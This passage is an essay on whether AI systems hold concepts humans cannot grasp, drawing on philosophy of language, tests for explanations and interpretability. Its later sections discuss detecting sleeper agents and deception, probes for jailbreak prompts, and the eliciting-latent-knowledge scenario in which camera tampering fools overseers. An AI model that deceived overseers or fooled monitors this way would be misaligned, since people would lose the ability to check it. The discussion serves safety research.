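7. So we can't make sense of a language that we could not translate at all.

Step 6 relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The last three words translate the German sentence. If nobody could translate a sentence, we would have nothing to put there. Step 6 is probably the most doubtful step. We can use Tarski's condition to check a theory of truth for a language we can translate, but it doesn't obviously follow that the idea of truth applies only to such languages.

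Davidson also considers a possible way around the argument, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replies that we would need to know that the Saturnians really were translating. If they seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

Davidson's small-scale example of interpretation is a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar kind of boat. The friend may have misidentified the boat or may use the word differently. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things, because we can't work out what their words mean without some idea of what they believe. But when a disagreement remains, no evidence can force us to attribute it to the other person's concepts rather than their beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position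 to judge that others had radically different concepts. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, since he thinks that claim makes no more sense than its opposite.

Davidson allows for local failures of translation. One language may have a word that applies to a set of things that no word or phrase in another language picks out. We can make sense of this because speakers of the two languages agree about so much else. A machine-only concept in a chess program would probably be a similar case, since we already understand the board, the moves and the aim of the game. So even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that networks lack such concepts.

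### People who never grow past nine

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He took Davidson to be committed to the view that people could in principle conceive of everything that exists. This view allows that someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about it now but could learn to.

Nagel asks us to imagine people whose minds never develop beyond the level of a nine-year-old. We understand truths that they never could, perhaps including many in mathematics. There might be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above a nine-year-old's, and they might understand truths that we never could. We can't say what those truths are, but we seem to understand the suggestion that they exist.

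Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this explains only why Nagel's conclusion is intuitive. Davidson departed from common sense because of the link between truth and translation, which Nagel doesn't discuss. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show it on the board. The child knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are, but can't follow the explanation, and further tests show that the child will never be able to follow one this complicated. The child's language can therefore express a truth that the child can't understand. In the same way, Davidson could accept that superior beings know things we could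 never understand, while insisting that our language can express them.

This is a good defence of Davidson, but it doesn't help interpretability researchers much. If nobody could follow the only accurate description of a network, they would gain little from having it in English.

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber compares people with squirrels in a post for Oxford University Press (2017). We can represent facts that a squirrel can't, and a creature with a brain the size of a truck might represent facts that we can't. Hofweber thinks it would be lucky if human brains were just good enough to represent every fact, so we shouldn't expect that they are.

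### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if no concept it can form would let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, as are the invisible parts of the spectrum.

A mind that cannot grasp a concept may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it might watch ice melt and always be puzzled by it. He thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but neither introspection nor brain science can lead us to that property.

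Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, accepts that some things may always be beyond human understanding, but he finds McGinn's case about consciousness very weak. One of his objections is that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand even the questions about them. McGinn needs an example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer.

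Dennett points out that people don't think with their brains alone. Without pencil and paper, we probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus. Language, writing and computers extend the range of concepts we can acquire, so people may be able to grasp concepts that the unaided brain can't.

Edward's child is close to the example Dennett asks for, since the child understands the question about the resignation but not the answer. Dennett could reply that the child needs better tools. With a written list of every possible defence, the child could confirm one at a time that each leads to checkmate. The child would then know the explanation was correct, but might still not see how it worked.

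Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, draw a similar distinction between being unable to produce the true theory of something and having that theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. They argue that McGinn's evidence supports at most the second kind of limit, because it consists largely of how baffled we feel. People can also fully grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. Similarly, a researcher can grasp and believe a simple but wrong label for a feature.

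### Grue

People may be able to define a concept easily and yet never use it. Nelson Goodman's example is the invented word "grue", which applies to green things that people examine before a certain date, say the start of 2030, and to blue things that they don't examine before then.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. We all expect it to be green. In Goodman's terms, "green" is projectible, meaning that we can extend it from past cases to new ones, and "grue" is not.

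Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before 2030 if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would think that our word was the artificial one. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in how we classify and justify things.

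W. V. Quine's more reassuring answer was that evolution shaped us to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner replies that this gives us some reason to trust the predicates we find natural, but doesn't show that the others would fail. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our inborn sense of similarity. Buckner suggests that networks may have started from a different sense of similarity, and that the non-robust features behind adversarial examples could be projectible even though they seem unnatural to us.

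A person may be able to define a concept but not hold it in mind. They may also be able to do both but not use the concept naturally, which would mean noticing it unprompted and relying on it to predict new cases.

| Concept | Can people define it? | Can they hold it in mind? | Do they use it naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grue | Yes | Yes | No |
| A score that combines 50 faint signs in an X-ray | Yes | No | No |
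| The look of a friend's face | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The concepts from AlphaZero may be more like the friend's face, since the grandmasters may have learned to use some that Schut could not clearly describe.

A correct definition of a network's concept may also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a network classified emeralds as grue. A researcher who had tested it only on emeralds examined before 2030 would find that "green" predicted its answers perfectly. Even with the right definition, she would have to work out what it implied for each new case, because her own sense of similarity would mislead her.

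### Structure or concept?

Cappelen and Dever (2024) apply these questions to AI in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They imagine a system that searches medical, weather and crime records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be an unknown disease, which would only need a name, or it could be something that doesn't fit categories such as "disease" or "violence".

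A follower of Davidson might say that we could always translate the system's output. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, we might recognise that the system was sorting things into categories but find that none of our own categories matched them. Second, Davidson's method is to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, and an AI system may not have beliefs or desires. The second reply is risky, because a Davidsonian could conclude that a system without beliefs has no concepts either.

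Researchers who study networks also have evidence unavailable to Davidson's interpreter. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that his interpreter can use only behaviour, whereas David Lewis's version of the project allows facts about internal mechanisms. It describes a third version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes that we usually discover other people's concepts through conversation, which works only if they are honest and share most of our concepts. Looking inside a network might avoid these requirements, though the essay says the idea may turn out to be incoherent.

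Suppose researchers find a direction in a chess program's activations, and removing it makes the program lose more games. Training a second program on positions where the direction is active improves its play, even in positions it has never seen. No formula built from human chess concepts predicts when the direction is active, and years of coaching fail to teach any human player to recognise it. This would be strong evidence of an alien concept. The second program resembles the Saturnians in Davidson's example, but the evidence doesn't depend on translating or interpreting anything it says, because we can count its wins instead.

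A Davidsonian can answer that this shows structure but not yet a concept. A key has no concept of a lock, even though its notches match the inside of the lock, the key stops working if someone files them off, and a locksmith can copy them onto another key that works just as well.

On this view, a concept must be something that one can apply wrongly, and Davidson argues that we can't attribute mistakes until we have an interpretation. For example, the autoencoder feature that was active on words starting with *b* was also active on "getBean". This is a mistake if the feature's concept is "starts with *b*", but not if it is "has a *b* near the start", and the activations alone aren't enough to determine which description is right. The structure itself also depends on human assumptions, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is already committed to the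 theory that features are linear and rarely active.

Cappelen and Dever take a similar worry seriously. They imagine someone who claims, based on where a pet rock's quartz crystals are, that the rock is saying it's snowing. Not just any structure can carry meaning, so they ask what meanings are for, such as explaining actions and judging whether those actions are reasonable. A system built to guide an economy can do that job well or badly, so attributing meanings to its internal states may help to explain and assess what it does. Attributing meanings to the rock's crystals doesn't help in this way, because the rock has no job to do.

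The chess program is also meant to win, so we can tell when it has made a bad move. But a bad move doesn't show that the program misapplied its concept, because it might have applied the concept correctly and lost for some other reason. The Davidsonian therefore seems right that we can't identify the concept from how well the program plays and how it works.

By Schut's definition, the network has a concept even if no one can translate it, because the second program learned from it and played better. The two sides are partly using the word "concept" differently. If we call the direction a mere structure, we can keep the principle that all concepts are translatable, but we still can't explain the moves that depend on that direction.

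The chess case also differs from the ignorance that usually interests philosophers. Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, suggests that facts we can't represent might be completely hidden and irrelevant to ordinary science. An alien concept in a network need not be hidden, since researchers could locate it, measure its effects, and even name it. For example, Cappelen and Dever define "gloobish" as having whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. Anyone can use this word correctly without understanding the feature, just as someone who can't read Greek can quote a line of it.

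They also suggest looking for a human concept that does a similar job. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", since one reports pain and the other expresses it, but a listener who treats them as equivalent will usually understand well enough. Such an approximate match might help us follow much of what a network does, though it could fail where the two concepts differ.

Even years of failed coaching would not prove that no human could grasp the chess concept. McGinn himself says that a long history of failure is suggestive but hardly conclusive. Players might still learn the concept with a better notation or a program that broke it into smaller steps.

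## How can an explanation be tested when no human holds the concept?

If years of coaching failed to teach any player a chess program's concept, it would be hard to tell whether the concept was beyond human players or the coaches were using a wrong description of it. A researcher who labels a feature "stripes" can check the label by looking at the pictures that activate the feature, because she already knows what stripes are. Nobody can make that check for a concept only the machine holds, and whether a description sounds sensible is not a reliable guide to whether it is correct.

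Researchers can often test the explanation against the network itself. Kim and colleagues define a machine concept as a property whose value for any input depends on some function of the machine, such as whether a particular neuron fires. If researchers can compute that value for new inputs, they can compare it with what the explanation implies, even if they don't understand the concept. If they can't compute it, they need a less direct measure, such as whether a chess player's rating improves after the player hears the explanation.

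| Test | What a pass shows | Must anyone understand the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new cases | The explanation fits inputs like those tested | No |
| Intervention | The feature affects the output, or responds to a particular change in the input | No |
| Compression | The explanation captures a regularity | No |
| Teaching another network | Examples of the concept share something learnable | No |
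| Teaching people | People can use the explanation | They must at least be able to apply it |
| Proof or experiment | A claim about the world is true | No, but someone or something must state the claim |

A wrong explanation can pass most of these tests.

### Two descriptions of one feature

Suppose a network predicts which factory pumps will fail from two readings, temperature (*T*) and vibration (*V*). One of its features is active on 200 of 1,000 test records, and researchers have two descriptions of it:

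- **Hot:** the feature is active if *T* is above 80.
- **Sum:** the feature is active if *T* + 2*V* is above 100.

Engineers know what a hot pump is, but they have no word for the sum and never think in terms of it. In the test records, the 200 pumps that activate the feature have readings of 90 and 20, and the other 800 have readings of 60 and 5. The sum, which counts the second reading twice, is 130 for the first group and 70 for the second. The description based on heat and the one based on the sum are both right for all 1,000 pumps.

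A second factory also supplies 1,000 records. Fifty of its pumps are cool but shake hard, with a temperature reading of 50 and a vibration reading of 30. Another fifty are hot but barely vibrate, with readings of 90 and 2. Their sums are 110 and 94, so the two descriptions give different answers for all 100 pumps. If the feature follows the sum, "hot" is correct for 900 of the records and the sum is correct for all 1,000.

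A program can discover this by applying both descriptions and searching for records on which they disagree, even if nobody finds the sum natural. But a person or an algorithm must first propose the sum. If "hot" were the only candidate and the researchers never looked beyond the first factory, it would keep its perfect score. Even a perfect score in both factories would not rule out another description that differs only for pumps neither factory owns.

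### Intervention

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two resemble Freiesleben's conditions. To test the third, a researcher copies activations from an input that has the property into the network's run on an input that lacks it. The network should then tend to treat the second input as if it had the property.

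In the pump example, copying the feature's activation from an overheated pump's record into a healthy pump's record should make the network predict a failure. Removing the feature should make the network's predictions worse. But the results would be the same whichever description of the feature was correct.

Researchers can test the two descriptions against each other by changing one reading in a record. If they take a record with a temperature of 90 and a vibration of 20 and lower the vibration to 2, the feature should stay active if it represents "hot" and switch off if it represents the sum. Swapping whole records would not separate the descriptions, because temperature and vibration would change together and both descriptions would predict the same result.

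### Compression and compact proofs

Another test is how much someone must write down to reproduce the feature's behaviour, counting both the explanation and a list of its exceptions. The explanation with the shorter total is better. Suppose "hot" takes 20 bits and the sum takes 40. In the first factory neither has exceptions, so "hot" has the shorter total even though it is wrong. In the second, specifying which 100 of the 1,000 records are exceptions to "hot" takes about 464 bits, so its total is about 484 bits, compared with 40 for the sum.

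Good compression shows that someone has found a regularity, but not that anyone understands it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file doesn't necessarily help a reader understand more than the original file does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend a method called compact proofs, which tests an explanation by using it to prove a minimum for the network's accuracy. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that calculates this minimum. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but this usually takes far too much computation. A good explanation gives a minimum close to the exact accuracy with much less computation.

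A small network might have a million possible inputs and give the right output for 99% of them. If an explanation correctly identifies which inputs the network treats alike, a program might be able to prove that accuracy is at least 95% by checking only one input from each of a thousand groups. If the explanation groups inputs that the network treats differently, the program can guarantee much less, perhaps only 40%.

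With this method, a wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. However, the proof doesn't use the wording of the explanation, so a researcher could group the inputs correctly, give the groups misleading names and still get a strong guarantee. Researchers also don't yet know how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

### Teaching another network

The student program in the AlphaZero study learned concepts from examples, not from descriptions, so its success is no evidence that any particular description of a concept is right.

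Researchers could test the descriptions by training one student on records labelled by "hot" and another on records labelled by the sum. In the first factory the labels would be identical, so the students would learn the same thing. With records from the second factory, the student trained on the sum should match the feature better.

Students can also learn patterns that nobody meant to teach. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures of dogs labelled "cat". The networks learned to recognise real cats, using patterns that people can't see. If someone had described what those pictures taught in terms of their visible content, the description would have been false, but the networks' success would have seemed to confirm it.

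### Ultra-strong machine learning

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in the 1980s that researchers should test what a machine has learned by trying to teach it to people. He had seen how little people could learn from a machine that played perfectly. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) retells his story of a chess endgame in which Ken Thompson's machine took its moves from an enormous look-up table that contained no reasons for them. Thompson invited international masters to play the side with the queen and try to win. The machine's defence seemed bizarre to them, for example when it separated its king from its rook, and they found the experience upsetting.

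As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) explains, Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning in 1988:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve with more data.
- **Strong:** the system also provides what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** people who receive these rules also perform better than people who study only the training data.

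Michie also wrote of a "human window", which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes as the limits that the brain's storage and computing power place on what people can understand.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned the highest level into an experiment. They define the comprehensibility of a rule, as quoted in *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), as people's average accuracy on new, randomly chosen cases after they have briefly studied the rule and put it away. Later studies measure an explanation's effect by comparing two groups:

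effect = average score with the explanation − average score with examples only.

If the groups score 75% and 60%, the effect is 15 percentage points.

This measures usefulness to people, which can differ from truth. In the second pump factory, people who learned "hot" would be right about 90% of the records. People who learned the sum would be right about all of them if they made no mistakes, but if arithmetic slips reduced their score to 85%, the wrong explanation, "hot", would have the larger effect.

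Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns rules in the form of short logic programs. In 2018 they reported that people couldn't learn a certain rule about relations from examples alone but could apply it after reading the computer's definition. People can evidently use some concepts that they would struggle to discover themselves.

Explanations can also do harm. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-person games using machine-learned rules. People did significantly better than those who learned by themselves if the rules fell within a "cognitive window", and significantly worse if they didn't. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people were better at learning an efficient way to sort things when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity.

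### Explanations written by language models

In those experiments on games and sorting, experts had designed templates that turned the learned programs into explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could write the explanations instead. Their logic program had learned to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit with few tests. Roughly, the best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives 0.54 bits.

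Several language models translated the program into plain English, and others rated the results. Human experts then checked the highest-rated quarter for technical errors and chose which explanations to use. Of the 144 participants included in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list.

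The groups' scores didn't differ significantly on any of the three tasks. The model-written explanations therefore failed the ultra-strong test, although experts had checked that they were correct. Ai and colleagues suspect the explanations were too long and complex for the task.

The researchers also divided the participants by how well they did on their first question. Among the 56 who did best, those who read the experts' explanations outscored both other groups by about one standard deviation on circuits. This difference is large, but it comes from an exploratory analysis with fewer than 20 people per group on average. Over all participants, the experts' explanations gave no significant benefit either, so the study doesn't show that language models explain worse than experts. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

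Splitting the possibilities in half is a familiar human idea, so these experiments test ways of teaching, not a concept that no one holds. But a computer can score the answers, so the examiner doesn't need to understand the concept.

### Imitation or understanding?

A person can also get the right answers by imitation, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero may have done. Cases where the usual cue is misleading should distinguish imitation from understanding, because someone who understands a strategy knows when not to use it.

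*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) studied how a machine's strategy passes from person to person. The 1,155 participants played a game on maps of 12 linked stops. Each player made ten moves, gaining or losing points on each link. A player could reach the links worth 400 points only by first taking at least three losses of 50, so the best possible score was 7 × 400 − 3 × 50, or 2,650. Someone who always took the largest immediate reward could score at most 2,000.

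A small neural network learned to accept the losses within a few minutes of training. The researchers then set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three first-generation players were machines. In later generations, each person saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one and watched that player's moves before trying new maps.

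Only one of the 600 people in the groups without machines discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with machines, people always learned the strategy in the next generation. In nine of these 15 groups, it lasted until the final generation, long after the machines were gone.

Players never saw the same map twice, so they couldn't succeed by copying a list of moves. In the later generations of the groups with machines, about 30% to 50% of players also wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. They knew nobody would pass these notes on. This is good evidence that many of them could state the strategy, not just follow it.

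The players' success is weaker evidence that they knew why the strategy worked. A player who had only learned "take the −50 link when you see one" would also do well on most of these maps. The researchers had removed the roughly 9% of maps on which always taking the largest immediate reward beat a rule of seeking losses. A better test would show players the whole map and include early losses that lead to no later gain. Only players who understood the strategy would avoid those losses.

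The strategy is also easy to put into words. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people couldn't learn and pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The main experiment shows that people can keep an idea they would rarely have found themselves, but it doesn't show whether they could keep a concept that is hard to put into words.

### From a trained network to a theorem

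Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a proof covers every case, including those nobody has examined. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used a trained network to find a new quantity in knot theory.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. To tell knots apart, mathematicians use invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. One of these, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. No one knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature. The search for one had four steps:

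1. Train a network to predict the signature from many geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% expected by chance.
2. Calculate how much the network's error changes with each measurement, on average. Three measurements stood out. They describe a tube-shaped surface around the knot and consist of a length λ along the knot and the two parts of a complex number μ for the loop around the tube.
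3. Train a new network on those three alone. It did about as well as the first.
4. Study how the three relate to the signature. The mathematicians found that the relationship became nearly a straight line if they combined the measurements into one number, which they called the natural slope.

The formula is

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ)/|μ|²,

where Re means the real part. For one knot, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51*i*, so the slope is 27.72 × (−1.28)/1.91, or about −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, and twice that is −16, which is fairly close. The slope also has a geometric meaning. Someone who starts on a loop around the tube and walks straight ahead at right angles to it will travel along the knot and eventually meet the loop again. The slope measures how far this path has shifted around the tube compared with the standard path along the knot.

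Davies and colleagues conjectured that the gap between twice a knot's signature and its slope is never more than a fixed multiple of its volume plus a constant. Several large collections of knots supported the conjecture, but the researchers then constructed knots that violate it.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, work out why. If one gives three strands running in the same direction *q* full twists, the slope changes by about −9*q* and twice the signature by about −8*q*. The gap therefore grows by about 1 with each twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. They proved a different bound, which holds for every knot of the type they studied:

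|2 × signature − slope| < *c* × volume/*r*³.

Here *c* is a constant and *r*, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. Heavy twisting makes *r* very small, so the bound allows the larger gap.

As the failed conjecture shows, a description can fit large and varied collections and still be false for examples that someone has to construct on purpose, so tests on new cases can miss its errors. The same project produced a conjecture in another field, representation theory, which held in about three million cases that computers checked, but only a proof could rule out a counterexample.

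But the theorem is about knots and doesn't show that the network calculated the slope. A simple linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time, but two equally accurate models can be wrong about different knots. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call an explanation faithful in their stronger sense only if its intermediate steps matched the network's own. One could test this by changing λ and μ together so that the slope stays the same, and checking whether the network's prediction changes.

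Outside mathematics, experiments take the place of proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each. A similar system could test a hypothesis that no person found natural. Biologists can also check AlphaFold's predicted protein structures in the laboratory, although Brinkmann and colleagues note that its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about proteins.

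Experiments on the world can also mislead us about whether an explanation of a network is correct. If engineers heated some pumps and shook others, they might find that only heat causes failures. The sum would then be wrong about why pumps fail, but it would still correctly describe the feature.

### Choosing between explanations that pass

Sometimes several explanations pass a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research teams explained how the same network solved an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms.

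To choose between such explanations, they turn to the philosophy of science for explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is fruitfulness, or success with observations that were not available when someone wrote the explanation. Others are simplicity and the ability to explain several things at once. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between fit and complexity:

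log P(observations given the explanation) − complexity.

Someone could make "hot" fit the second factory by changing it to "hot, unless the pump barely vibrates, or cool but shaking hard". Suppose this new label takes 80 bits. It fits every record in both factories, as the sum does, but the sum takes only 40 bits. The two explanations make different predictions for a warm pump with readings of 70 and 18. Its sum is 106, so the feature should be active, but under the new label it should be inactive because the pump is neither hot nor shaking hard.

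However, simplicity is a risky guide to machine-only concepts, because the length of a description depends on the available words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define length relative to a background theory, and they acknowledge that interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. If engineers coined the word "strain" for *T* + 2*V*, "high strain" would be about as short as "hot". Until then, the machine's concept takes longer to describe because people haven't needed a word for it.

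One fair solution is to count a new word's definition once and then see how much the word explains. If ten other features also depended on the sum, defining "strain" would be simpler than patching ten descriptions. The term "natural slope" is justified in this way, because the theorem about it also restricts which surgeries on a knot (ways of cutting out the knot and filling the gap) can produce exceptional spaces, and it gives information about surfaces in four dimensions.

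Even then, the most elegant explanation could be wrong about a particular network, because training doesn't guarantee an elegant solution. A network could use the patched version of "hot". The neuron that grew from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" is a similar patchwork, and a neat description of it would be false. So explanatory virtues are better for deciding which explanation to test next than for settling which is true.

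### Planting a concept

Researchers could measure how reliable these tests are by running them on networks for which they already know the right answer. Schut used Elements, a collection of artificial pictures in which each shape has a chosen colour, size, pattern and position, and combinations of these define the classes. In a version where red was associated with triangles, TCAV gave "red" a higher score for the class of striped triangles, although colour is not part of that class's definition. Schut attributes this to entanglement between the concept vectors.

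The same approach could work with a planted concept that people don't have, unlike stripes or triangles. A researcher could combine 50 measurements into a rule using random weights, train a network to follow it, and give the network to a second team without revealing the rule. The second team would try to explain the network, and a computer would compare their explanation with the rule on inputs where more familiar descriptions give the wrong answer.

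The network might learn a shortcut instead of the planted rule, so the researcher would have to check for this or write the rule directly into the network's weights. A harder problem is that somebody knows the planted rule's definition, which makes the rule more like "grue" than like a concept that nobody can define. A method that works on planted rules might still fail on stranger concepts.

A planted concept could also show how often a method gives a confident but false answer. Suppose the rule comes from another network with random weights, so it probably has no short description. A good method should then report failure. If it instead labels the feature "knitwear" or "political leaders" and the label scores highly, we should trust similar labels less when the right answer is unknown.

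### When one model judges another's explanation

When people can't assess an explanation, another AI system could judge it, but that system may lack the concept too, or may favor explanations that merely sound good. In the study by Ai and colleagues, the three judges rated explanations written by language models above templates from earlier studies, although those templates had succeeded in teaching people. Two of the judges were also among the models that wrote explanations. The researchers added a third that only judged, but it could still share the others' biases.

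Circularity is much less of a danger when the judge has to use the explanation rather than rate it, as in label scores and plug-in evaluation. The network's behaviour then determines the right answers, so the judge's approval doesn't affect the result.

A model could still pass this kind of test by interpreting the words in a way people would not, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack". An explanation that relied on such a word could be accurate for both models but mislead every human reader. Researchers would discover this only by also testing the explanation on people.

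## Can named concepts support a claim that a model is safe?

A misleading explanation is most harmful when people use it to decide whether a model is safe. A developer might want interpretability to support a detection or an all-clear. A detection is the claim that some dangerous concept, such as deceiving the user, is active in the model. An all-clear is the claim that nothing dangerous is happening inside it.

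Detection requires only the presence claim, for a single concept. For example, Barez and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests miss. Researchers could still detect this behaviour from the models' activations without explaining the rest of the network. But a detection can be wrong or misleading. The concept of deception should also be active when a model summarises a spy novel, so finding it active doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone.

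A claim that a model is safe is much harder to support because it is about everything in the network that could cause harm. Even the coverage claim is too weak to support it, since human concepts could account for most of what matters and still leave out a dangerous mechanism. The expressibility claim would help if it were true, because people could read an accurate description of every feature. But they would still have to work out what the features do together. If some features can't be described, people would have to test what those features do to rule out harm.

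Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. Suppose that before the search there was a 10% chance that the model had such a circuit, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would recognise it if they examined it. Finding none lowers the chance only to 0.07/0.97, or 7.2%. Examining 90% of the computations would lower it to 1.1%. But if the team would recognise the circuit only half the time, perhaps because the labels on its parts don't suggest deception, examining 90% would lower the chance only to 5.8%.

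### Detecting a danger people can name

When people know what they are looking for, simple probes have done better than sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods, applied to the open model Gemma 2 9B, detected whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

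The researchers trained the probes on some jailbreaks and innocent tasks and tested them on others from different collections. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. Probes limited to one autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones.

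The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few clean features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the relevant concepts or lost information about them. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which supports the idea that it lost information. Either way, as with the first letters of words, a probe could detect a human concept that no single autoencoder feature matched.

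The autoencoder did help clean the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that seemed to detect question marks was one of the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

This was only one task, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 113 classification tasks. On average, autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary ones, including when data were scarce or labels were unreliable. Simpler methods could also find many of the accidental patterns that autoencoders reveal. Smith's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but still considered them useful for exploring unexplained failures.

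Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 may still fail on some new kinds of prompts. The lie detectors in an earlier section also seemed to work well until researchers separated truth from obedience.

### Finding a danger nobody has listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these results don't count against using sparse autoencoders for discovery. Researchers can search an autoencoder's features for those related to some outcome. For example, researchers in one study had a model write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

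Imperfect features are also less of a problem for discovery than for monitoring. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines themselves and check. The hypothesis is still useful if the feature misses some of those headlines, but a monitor fails on every harmful prompt it misses.

This division of labour is sensible, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a limited sense. They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand, even if people already understand it. Their example is "surprise", which might turn out to predict clicks. In practice, they also define concepts by their descriptions in ordinary language. Autoencoders could therefore help an auditor find a familiar danger that she had forgotten to look for, but they are less likely to help with a danger she wouldn't recognise from a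 label.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a danger that people can name may be hard to detect if they can't tell when it is present. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery, and a network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system picks actions whose forecasts look good to people.

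Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there, so the researchers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer.

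Two very different reporters could pass this training. One, a direct translator, translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The other, a human simulator, computes what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
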